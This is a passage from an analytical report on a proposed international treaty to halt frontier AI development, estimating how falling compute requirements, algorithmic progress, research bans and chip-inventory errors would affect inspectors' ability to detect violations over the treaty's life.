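Countries outside the treaty could continue algorithmic research openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The draft treaty would deny non-members AI chips and the machines that make them, which would slow their research without ending it. If non-members published their results, a violator inside a member country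 could read them, and its government's duty not to share prohibited research would make little difference.

Small experiments are the easiest to hide. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Scher also cites industry researchers who say that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail at scale, so a covert team would sooner or later want more chips, which would make it easier to detect. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues warn that well-concealed sites, such as underwater data centers, would be hard to find with satellites and similar methods.

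### Models that people have already downloaded

A research ban does nothing about model weights that are already public. If a released model has the dangerous capability, a violator needs no training compute, and the significant quantity is the compute needed to run the model. If the model falls slightly short of that capability, the violator needs only enough compute to train it further.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using released weights. They try to prevent large modifications instead, with the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. But a violator still benefits from the earlier training. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so someone who adds 10^23 FLOP is building on fifty times that much compute.

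Open models are not far behind closed ones. Scher estimates that open research lags by several months, and Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and several others that release their weights, are six months behind American ones. If a treaty stopped frontier training, the public would still have models about as good as the best closed ones of six months earlier. A hostile government might also have the closed models, because Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state.

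Article VIII of the draft restricts improvements to training methods, but its wording doesn't clearly cover the algorithms used to run models, although the commentary says the prohibition should cover them too. Researchers might therefore remain free to get more out of a released model with better prompts or software tools, which require no training.

A treaty would be much easier to enforce if it took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that once someone has trained one, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which requires more invasive monitoring.

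### What happened under earlier restrictions

The drafts rely most on the precedent of nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. Some of this information has leaked anyway. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done better at limiting the number of nuclear states. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, acquired weapons, and so did North Korea, a former member.

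The nuclear comparison is too favorable to an AI ban. Someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and better designs don't cut the amount required several-fold every year. AI companies have also already published many of their methods, so secrecy would start late.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a more discouraging case. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that bans such weapons and then secretly ran a large program for nearly two decades. A state that is determined enough can evidently keep many specialists working on something it has promised to give up. However, the convention had no inspectors, whereas the AI drafts provide for them, and biologists don't depend on anything like the AI chip supply chain. On the other hand, a team looking for more efficient algorithms could be far smaller than the Soviet program and therefore easier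 to hide.

Cryptography is the closest match in subject, because the restricted knowledge consisted of algorithms. The United States treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996 and placed secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents. Academic researchers still published public-key encryption, which much of internet security now relies on, in the 1970s. But these rules applied in one country and mainly covered exports and patents, and nobody went to prison just for studying the subject. A treaty that made the research itself a crime in most of the world would deter many more people.

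None of these cases gives a percentage that negotiators could apply to AI, but they suggest that open research would fall sharply and that the most determined governments might continue theirs.

### A range for *g* under a ban

Scher offers an informal estimate that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He expects prison sentences and social stigma to deter most researchers, and investors to withdraw. He calls the figure speculative. Putting it into the research production function gives these rates just after the ban:

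| Research effort left | λ | *g* if it was 3 | *g* if it was 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.42 | 2.07 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.26 |

With λ at 0.5, teams had been duplicating much of each other's work, so losing most of them does less damage.

The table assumes that the remaining researchers share their results. Covert teams mostly couldn't, so a single violator might progress more slowly than the table indicates. Non-members who kept publishing would raise the rate of progress, and so would better data. A central value of 1.2 for the rate seems reasonable, with a range of 1.0 to 2.1. This rate does not include the one-time reduction from unpublished methods.

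AI systems that can do the research themselves are the most likely reason this range would be badly wrong. If a violator could run such systems on hidden chips, it would hardly matter that most human researchers had stopped. Negotiators who expect this should use the rates for slowed research, with a central value of 2 and a high value of 3.2.

### The case against a ban

The objection that concerns scientists most directly is that a ban would harm science. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, but concede that restrictions on AI research may have to be fairly broad. Their hope about other fields is optimistic, since people who build medical or climate models use the same training methods as everyone else.

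They defend the ban by arguing that if compute needs kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A rough calculation supports this. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 64 H100s for 180 days, and MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the same run would need roughly 190 to 640 home computers. At a *g* of 3, one home computer would be enough after five or six years, ignoring limits such as memory. At 2, the central value for slowed research, it would take eight or nine years, and at 1.2 it would take about 30. A ban could therefore postpone the problem for decades if it worked about as well as in the central estimate.

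The ban's boundaries would be vague. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers. The technical body could redefine restricted research as the field changed, and its director could do so immediately for up to 30 days if delay posed a security risk. This would help the treaty keep up with new methods, but researchers would face criminal penalties under rules that could change overnight. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, which would at least prevent accidental violations. It is also unclear whether the US Constitution allows such restrictions on speech, since the *Progressive* case ended before the Supreme Court could rule.

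Enforcing a ban could require severe surveillance. Scher's catalog includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces without personal phones, and lie detectors, which he notes are scientifically unproven as screening tools. The book's draft includes tracking the whereabouts of former AI researchers as well as their jobs. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could leave power with one to ten people, which would be a greater danger to freedom. They add that narrow legal authority and international oversight would reduce abuse. Their reply is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence is likely without a ban.

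A ban would also make *g* much harder to measure, because nearly all estimates depend on published models, papers and contests, many of which would disappear. To compensate, the draft lets the technical body test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. But those models may use only approved methods, so the body could learn nothing from their scores about progress in secret laboratories unless a developer broke the rules on a monitored cluster. Scher suggests looking for models that perform better than their training should allow, but says nobody can yet predict performance well enough for this to prove a violation. The test results would be secret by default, so outside researchers could not check whether the official estimate of *g* was still right.

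## Calculating how fast the significant quantity falls over a treaty's life

The evidence so far suggests an annual efficiency factor of about 10 if research continues freely, 2 if a treaty limits the compute used for research, and 1.2 if a treaty bans the research. Applying those rates to a starting quantity shows when inspectors' task would become harder. Koopmanschap and Barten do not calculate these dates. They assess enforcement at fixed facility sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100, and say that the urgency of better detection depends on how fast the threshold falls.

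### The projection

Let Q(0) be the significant quantity, in H100-equivalents, on the day the treaty takes effect. At a constant *g*, it falls in the same way as the training compute:

Q(t) = Q(0) / g^t

and the time it takes to fall from Q(0) to a smaller quantity q is

t = ln(Q(0) / q) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The example used from here on starts with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which represents a 2025 frontier training run and is not an estimate of how much compute a dangerous model needs. The violator trains for one year. An H100 running at 10^15 usable operations per second performs about 3.16 × 10^22 operations in that time, so the run takes about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

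Two thresholds matter as the significant quantity falls. The first is 1,000 H100-equivalents, at which a facility can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket and so no longer stands out from above. The second is 16, the largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025. Once the significant quantity falls to 16, a violator can do the training on a cluster it may legally keep unmonitored, and even a perfect chip inventory would not prevent this.

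| *g* | What the rate stands for | Years to 1,000 | Years to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Research ban (illustration) | 15 | 38 |
| 1.5 | Research ban that works less well (illustration) | 7 | 17 |
| 2 | Legal research with limited compute | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | Free research, low case | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 6 | Free research, trend among the most capable models | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | Free research, central case | 1.2 | 3.0 |
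| 20 | Free research, Scher's one-year forecast | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The values below 3 are judgments rather than measurements. Each date is when the run starts, so the violator would have a finished model a year later.

The significant quantity could fall below 16. If one H100 equals 3 to 10 home computers, as before, a single home computer would be enough for the example run after about five years at a *g* of 10, ten years at 3, or 60 years at 1.2. *The Closing Window* suggests that control through compute would probably fail at about that point.

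*The Closing Window* also argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. In the table, however, the quantity takes nearly a year to fall to 1,000 even at a *g* of 20. The estimate of a few months is right only if the treaty starts with a small margin or *g* is above 20.

A treaty may well start with a small margin, because methods keep improving while governments negotiate. When MIRI explained its limits, it imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years later. If 16,000 H100-equivalents were the right figure when talks began, and free research continued at a *g* of 10 for two years, the treaty would begin with a significant quantity of 160. Even if a ban immediately lowered *g* to 1.2, the quantity would reach 16 after about 13 years, compared with 38 years from a start of 16,000. For a violator who also obtained unpublished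 methods that cut its compute needs threefold, it would reach 16 about six years sooner. *The Closing Window* classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so the treaty would be unlikely to regain the lost margin.

### Errors in the rate and in the starting quantity

Both inputs to the formula are uncertain. If negotiators set Q(0) ten times too high, their estimate is ten times too high in every later year, whereas an error in *g* compounds, making the estimate wrong by a larger factor each year.

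Suppose they believe that a ban holds *g* at 1.2 when the true rate is 2. They will overestimate the significant quantity by a factor of 1.7 after one year and 13 after five. After ten years the factor is 165, and they believe that a violator needs 2,600 H100-equivalents when 16 are enough. After four and a half years, the error from using the wrong rate is larger than the error from a starting quantity that was wrong by a factor of ten. If research continues freely, the evidence is consistent with any *g* from 3 to 60, and the quantities calculated from those two rates differ by more than a factor of ten after about nine months.

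The same comparison works for dates. A tenfold error in Q(0) shifts every date in the table by

ln 10 / ln g

years, which is one year at a *g* of 10, about two years at 3 and nearly 13 years at 1.2. Raising *g* from 1.2 to 2 brings forward the date on which 16 chips are enough by 28 years.

But the error in the starting quantity could be much larger than tenfold. The training limits in the treaty drafts run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A violator could reach the lowest limit in a year with 32 H100s and the highest with 32,000. A thousandfold error in Q(0) would outweigh the difference between a *g* of 1.2 and a *g* of 2 for the first 13 years. If a ban worked and the treaty lasted only a few years, negotiators would gain more from a better estimate of Q(0), but if the halt lasted decades, they would gain more from knowing *g*.

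### Sudden gains

The formula describes only the steady trend, which is one of three risks that Scher and colleagues see in continued research. The others are sudden large innovations and approaches to AI other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks, on which present systems depend). If compute needs fell by exactly threefold a year, Scher and colleagues expect there would be plenty of warning before the agreement became unstable. A sudden innovation might come with very little warning.

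An innovation that divides compute needs by J is a step in the curve. It uses up

ln J / ln g

years of the trend. The example that Scher and colleagues give is the Transformer, for which they take a 7.2-fold gain, at the low end of the published estimates. At a *g* of 3 that is worth 1.8 years, which they round to two. At 1.2 it is worth nearly 11.

In the running example, if a ban holds *g* to 1.2, the significant quantity falls from 16,000 to about 9,300 in three years. If somebody then publishes a method with a 7.2-fold gain, the quantity drops to about 1,300 at once. It will then reach 1,000 in less than a year and a half instead of 12 years, and 16 in year 27 instead of year 38. The gain divides the quantity by the same factor whatever *g* is, but it brings these dates forward by far more years when a ban is successful, because the slow trend would have taken so long to produce the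 same drop.

Analysts should be careful about adding steps to rates measured in the past. The Transformer appeared in the middle of the period that Ho and colleagues studied, so their threefold trend already includes it. Adding a step for a second Transformer would partly count the same kind of progress twice.

The reverse problem arises under a ban. An average efficiency gain of a factor of 1.2 a year could result from 11 years of no progress followed by one Transformer-sized discovery. Inspectors watching for a gradual decline would see nothing during those years. If the discovery came in the second year instead of the eleventh, the real significant quantity would then be about a fifth of what the smooth curve predicts. A covert team might also make the discovery and keep it secret, so that the significant quantity would fall for that team alone, without anyone else knowing.

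Steps of this size can come from new network designs and also from improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an analysis of these later improvements. In particular domains, one such improvement often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. A hundredfold step equals 25 years of the trend at a *g* of 1.2. The effect on general ability would be smaller, since each gain applied only to some tasks, but a treaty aimed at preventing one specific capability might be exposed to the full gain.

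Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or of compute spent while a model runs. *The Closing Window* places current "reasoning" models somewhere between ordinary progress and a new approach to AI. It adds that if a model must run for a very long time to become dangerous, only large clusters may be able to run it that long, and inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters.

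### A different approach to AI

Scher and colleagues expect that approaches other than deep learning, if any succeeded, would probably use far less compute, and they say their agreement would not be robust to such a success. A new approach would have its own starting quantity, unrelated to the old one, so it can't be treated as a change in *g*. If it needed a thousandth of the compute, the significant quantity in the example would fall from 16,000 H100-equivalents to 16 as soon as somebody made it work.

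What would happen after that is just as uncertain. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms, most of them unrelated to AI. For very large problems, nearly half of the algorithm classes had hardly become more efficient over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years (a *g* of 1.3 to 2), and another quarter had improved faster. A new approach might therefore make one large gain and then stagnate, or it might improve as quickly as deep learning has. Counting chips would not reveal either in advance. Scher and colleagues say that the research restrictions could expand to cover other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, though somebody would have to recognize them early.

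### A rate that changes over time

When *g* varies from year to year, the yearly factors multiply:

Q(t) = Q(0) / (g₁ × g₂ × … × g_t)

This makes little difference if research is slowed. With the cautious values suggested earlier, 6 in the first year and 3.2 afterwards, the example reaches 16 after 5.4 years, compared with 5.9 years at a constant 3.2. The difference could be large if AI systems took over the research.

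Eth and Davidson explain why with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI systems. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the third takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

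Whether progress accelerates depends on how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adjusts that figure for experiment compute, post-training and other effects, and arrives at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both ranges include values above and below 1, so the evidence is consistent with either outcome. Even if progress slows, it could be fast at first. At a value of 0.7 and an initial doubling time of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate a gain of about 30-fold in the first year.

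That 30 isn't a suitable value for *g* in the formula, because it measures how much useful work AI systems do on a fixed stock of chips, including the benefit of new abilities. The compute needed for one fixed ability might fall faster or more slowly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also cautions that a single efficiency number doesn't show this difference. Both analyses of automated research also assume a developer with a very large stock of chips, whereas a violator with a few hundred chips could run far fewer AI researchers.

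### Whether the fall has a floor

No software could make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert, so the significant quantity must stop falling at some point. If it stopped above 16 H100-equivalents, the last column of the table would be wrong, and a treaty could last much longer than the formula implies.

Researchers who look for a minimum usually start from people, who learn to do expert work with one brain in about 30 years. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. His main method was to estimate how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He found 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. He gave less than a 10 percent chance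 that matching the brain takes more than 10^21. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP. The wider range looks like this:

| Brain's operations per second | FLOP in 30 years | H100-equivalents for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 0.3 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 32 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 3,200 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 32 million |

If the second row were a true floor, the example would stop falling at 32 H100-equivalents, twice the number that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. But the plausible range runs from less than one chip to 3,200, so it can't tell negotiators whether the quantity would ever reach either marker. (That MIRI's limit on training runs is also 10^24 FLOP is a coincidence.)

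No row is a minimum, either. Carlsmith says that none of his methods directly reveals the smallest sufficient amount, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. His figures estimate what would be enough given the right software, which may be very hard to create. They also describe running a brain, so using 30 years of that as an estimate of training compute assumes that a machine could start with everything evolution has built into a newborn. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reviews an attempt by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra to account for evolution's contribution. Her estimates of the training compute for a human-level model range from about 10^24 FLOP for one lifetime to 10^50 for all the computation that animals performed during evolution.

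These figures are less independent than they look. Cotra's whole range depends on one estimate of the brain's speed, Carlsmith's 10^15, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses it, so if that estimate is wrong, the other figures are too.

Another approach is to estimate how far present methods are from the best possible ones. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note they call rough, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software could do the work of about 10^13 times more compute, with a range of 10^9 to 10^17. They assume a future model trained with 10^29 FLOP, which is 10^5 times the human lifetime figure, and multiply that gap by a further 10^4 to 10^12 because human learning is itself inefficient.

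Forethought breaks down that second part. By the standards of language models, a brain has too many connections for the amount of experience it receives, and correcting this could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the physical constraints on brain tissue another 3 to 100. Together with four smaller gains, these multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought lowers the upper estimate to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Starting from an assumed model of 10^28 FLOP, it puts the total room for improvement at a factor of 10^6 to 10^16.

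Dividing 10^28 by those numbers would misuse Forethought's estimate, which is of the room to gain capability with a fixed amount of compute. A treaty needs an estimate of how far compute could fall for a fixed capability. Forethought doesn't give one, but it thinks this room could be much smaller, since nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. The division would leave between 10^12 and 10^22 FLOP. An H100 performs 10^12 operations in a thousandth of a second and 10^22 in about four months, so taking the result at face value would mean that no floor would ever help a treaty.

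Past data can't easily fill the gap. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured progress both as less compute for the same score and as a higher score for the same compute, but they had too few older models of different sizes to tell how progress depends on scale. The largest gain for which Forethought found direct evidence was about 100-fold, over three years, at the level of GPT-2, which is tiny compared with the gains it considers possible. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author explains that the figures for going beyond the brain came from asking people to guess, and calls them "especially speculative".

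All these estimates are for human-level ability learned from scratch. The floor would be lower for a narrower ability, such as competent AI research, or for a violator who starts from an existing model.

Memory sets a more tangible limit, because a violator needs enough chips to hold the model. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could store such a model, although training it would take more. Thirteen is already below the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, and a smaller model of the same ability would need fewer.

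## Whether chip inventories can be kept accurate enough

In the running example, a violator needs about 16,000 H100-equivalents on the day the treaty takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore lose track of at most one H100-equivalent in 1,250. That limit tightens to one in 20,000 when the significant quantity falls to 1,000, and to one in 1.25 million when it falls to 16.

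The stock has grown since 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its page *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold growth in total capacity over a year. At that pace, the stock would have passed 40 million by the end of September 2026, which halves each of these shares.

Inspectors also count physical chips, and one new chip can do the work of several H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that ratio, 6,400 of those chips equal 16,000 H100s, and 400 equal 1,000. As chips get faster, inspectors can let fewer of them go unaccounted for.

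### Why the share can mislead

The danger depends on the number of missing chips rather than the percentage, which only measures how good the bookkeeping is. Suppose one country holds 10 million H100-equivalents and can't account for 0.1 percent of them, while another holds 20,000 and can't account for 10 percent. The first country is missing 10,000 and the second only 2,000, even though the second keeps much worse records.

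A fixed percentage is a poor tolerance for missing chips while the stock is growing, because the number missing can grow with the stock while the training run that the treaty has to prevent doesn't get any larger. An inventory that is 99.9 percent complete omits 20,000 H100-equivalents from a stock of 20 million and 40,000 from a stock of 40 million.

New production adds to the problem. If the stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026, chipmakers will add about 32 million H100-equivalents. Losing one in 10,000 of these between the factory and the data center would leave 3,200 unaccounted for, more than three times the significant quantity once it has fallen to 1,000.

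Missing chips are less dangerous if they are scattered. A thousand owners with 20 unregistered H100s each could not carry out the example run unless someone gathered or linked the chips. But inspectors can't assume that missing chips are scattered, so a cautious treaty would apply the tolerance to the total number missing.

### What public records can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to see how many chips an outsider can trace. Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch AI's figure in that unit. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

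Possibly only a few of those 4.5 million are hidden. Epoch AI doesn't break down the Chinese total by company, and its *Methodology* explains that "other" includes known smaller owners, such as Tesla. Epoch AI starts with the chipmakers' revenue, uses company statements and analysts' estimates to work out what the large buyers own, and assigns the remainder to "other". It has no list of serial numbers to check these figures against.

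A mistake about one large buyer can therefore add nonexistent chips to the count. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group discovered in April that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had inflated both "other" and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5 percent of the stock and more than 60 times the 16,000 in the example. It was about as large as the amount Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for after extensive tracing.

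The delay between sale and installation produces another large gap. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming that installation takes about three months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which may be weeks or months before the final customer switches the chips on. An inspector who compared sales with running chips at the end of 2025 would therefore find about 4 million H100-equivalents missing even if nobody had cheated. To account for them, a treaty's inventory would have to record every handover between the chipmaker and the final customer.

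The total also depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million for China leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. An inventory should count a rented chip once, where it is located, and record separately who uses it.

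Inspectors may know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's stock. By September 2026 it had located an estimated 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. That is quick progress for a research group working from satellite images and building permits, but it began with the largest sites, which are the easiest to find.

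Governments could do much better than this, because they can order owners to declare their chips and compare the declarations with customs, tax and purchase records. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors could cover most of the stock by dealing with those five. But even a perfect count there would have missed the nearly 6 million H100-equivalents that others owned.

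### How errors arise when the items are countable

Nuclear inspectors expect a measurement error of 1 percent at a reprocessing plant. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the same error would amount to 200,000, which would make a tolerance of 16,000 meaningless. Counting chips avoids that error, and the remaining errors come from missing records, false declarations and diversion.

Although chips can be counted, errors in a chip inventory are harder to allow for than errors in measuring nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how large their measurement error is, but nobody knows in advance how many chips a company sold years ago to a buyer that has since closed, or how many broken ones somebody threw away without keeping a record.

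False declarations are easier to deal with. To find out whether owners have declared chips that they no longer have, inspectors can check a random sample. If D of N declared chips are absent and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they miss every absent chip is about

(1 − n/N)^D

Suppose owners declare 20 million H100s and 16,000 are missing. Checking about 3,700 at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1,000 are missing, they need to check about 60,000, and if 16 are missing, about 3.4 million. The number of checks rises nearly as fast as the significant quantity falls. At a *g* of 10, inspectors would need about ten times as many checks each year as the year before, and at a *g* of 1.2, about 20 percent more.

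Sampling reveals nothing, however, about chips that nobody declared.

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can leave a legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations by the end of 2025. Its central estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling and false allegations, is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of that interval is 18 times the 16,000 in the example.

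The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimate for 2024, 169,000 chips, is close to the median of about 140,000 from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's.

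One alleged case closely resembles a failed inventory. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports. When Nvidia cataloged the company's sites, it found servers and racks holding the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 to about 111,000 H100-equivalents but says that possibly none went to China. The shortfall was about seven times the significant quantity in the example, even though the company and its sites were known.

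The smuggling figures probably overstate how much smuggling a treaty would face. The United States imposed the export rules alone, and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese officials had little reason to stop the trade. If China joined a treaty, its government would have to make owners register those chips, and many could enter the inventory on the first day. But the cases show that a paper trail can end at a front company, and that even a large chipmaker cannot always say where its products went.

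### Which checks fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They ask which of these becomes impossible as violations require less compute.

A smaller significant quantity doesn't weaken the monitoring of known chips, because inspectors deal with each chip individually, but it does raise the cost because more people have enough hardware to break the rules. If inspectors can't establish what a facility is doing, they can have its power cut. This approach assumes that the chips are specialized AI chips in known facilities. Older and general-purpose chips often lack built-in security features, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether outside sensors could make up for that in every case.

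New chips are also fairly easy to track, because the supply chain passes through so few companies. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Governments could halt production if tracking failed. As the significant quantity falls, stealing enough chips in transit gets easier, and a secret factory might eventually be able to make enough simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centers to become undetectable before that happens, since a factory is larger than the data center it would supply.

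Finding hidden chips is the task that fails, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of that size to search.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Labeled data centers above that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
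| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Cooling towers reveal a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the chips fit into about 2,000 square meters and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents is harder to spot, because it uses a type of cooling equipment found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Electricity records don't help much at that size either, because millions of mid-sized commercial customers use a similar amount of power.

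Inspectors would also need permission for some of the methods. Satellites can photograph any country, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and electricity records require the cooperation of its power companies. A government hiding a facility could refuse both.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10,000 mark is thin. It comes from one openly published project, which trained a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to show that smaller sites can't be detected, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But Koopmanschap and Barten are also very uncertain how far deliberate concealment could raise the mark. They leave out legal obstacles, how to check that another government enforces the rules at home, and what should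 happen after inspectors find a violation.

If tracking new production works as well as expected, inspectors only need to search for hidden chips when the treaty begins, because no more can disappear afterwards. The accuracy of the inventory would then depend mostly on the first count. Governments could make that count easier by requiring factories to record serial numbers and buyers before any treaty exists. Because the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips sold in the past two years make up about 85 percent of it. After two years of good records, inspectors would still have to reconstruct the history of the other 15 percent, which is about 6 million H100-equivalents in a stock of 40 million.

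### Whether hidden chips would wear out in time

Chips that escape the first count will eventually fail, and if inspectors track new production, a violator will find it hard to replace them. The hidden stock and the significant quantity therefore both shrink, and what matters is which one shrinks faster. If a fraction f of the hidden chips fails each year, the hidden stock H as a multiple of the significant quantity Q is

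H(t) / Q(t) = [H(0) / Q(0)] × [g × (1 − f)]^t

Failures keep pace only if *g* × (1 − *f*) is at most 1, so *g* can be at most 1 / (1 − *f*).

Good figures for *f* are lacking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives no yearly failure rate. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact figures are disputed. The table therefore starts from *g* and shows how quickly chips would have to fail. The last column assumes that chips are equally likely to fail at any age.

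| *g* | Share of hidden chips that must fail each year | Average life of a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 50% | 17 months |
| 3 | 67% | 11 months |
| 10 | 90% | 5 months |

A chip life of "several years" might be short enough at a *g* of 1.2, the central value for a research ban, and perhaps at 1.5. It is far too long at 2 or above, so a treaty that left research legal could not rely on chips wearing out.

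Commercial lifetimes may also be a poor guide to how long a violator would use a chip. A company might retire a working chip because newer ones do the same job more cheaply, but a violator who can't buy newer ones would keep it. An old H100 performs as many operations per second as it did when new.

Suppose that 10 percent of hidden chips fail each year and that the first count misses 8,000 H100-equivalents, half the significant quantity in the example. At a *g* of 1.2, the significant quantity would fall to the size of the hidden stock after 9 years, compared with 3.8 years if no chips failed. Failures add only about two months at a *g* of 2 and about five days at a *g* of 10.

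Inspectors also cannot wait for attrition to make up for a bad first count. At the same rate of 10 percent a year, a hidden stock of 1 million chips would take 39 years to shrink to 16,000, even if training methods stopped improving.

Governments could make missing chips expire much sooner. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review include chips that run only with a valid license. If the license had to be renewed every few months, a missing chip would stop working soon enough to outpace even a *g* of 10. But many of the tens of millions of chips already sold may lack features secure enough for this.

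### What other kinds of verification can add

Inspectors don't have to rely on the inventory alone. Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews, describe six layers of verification that states could combine:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
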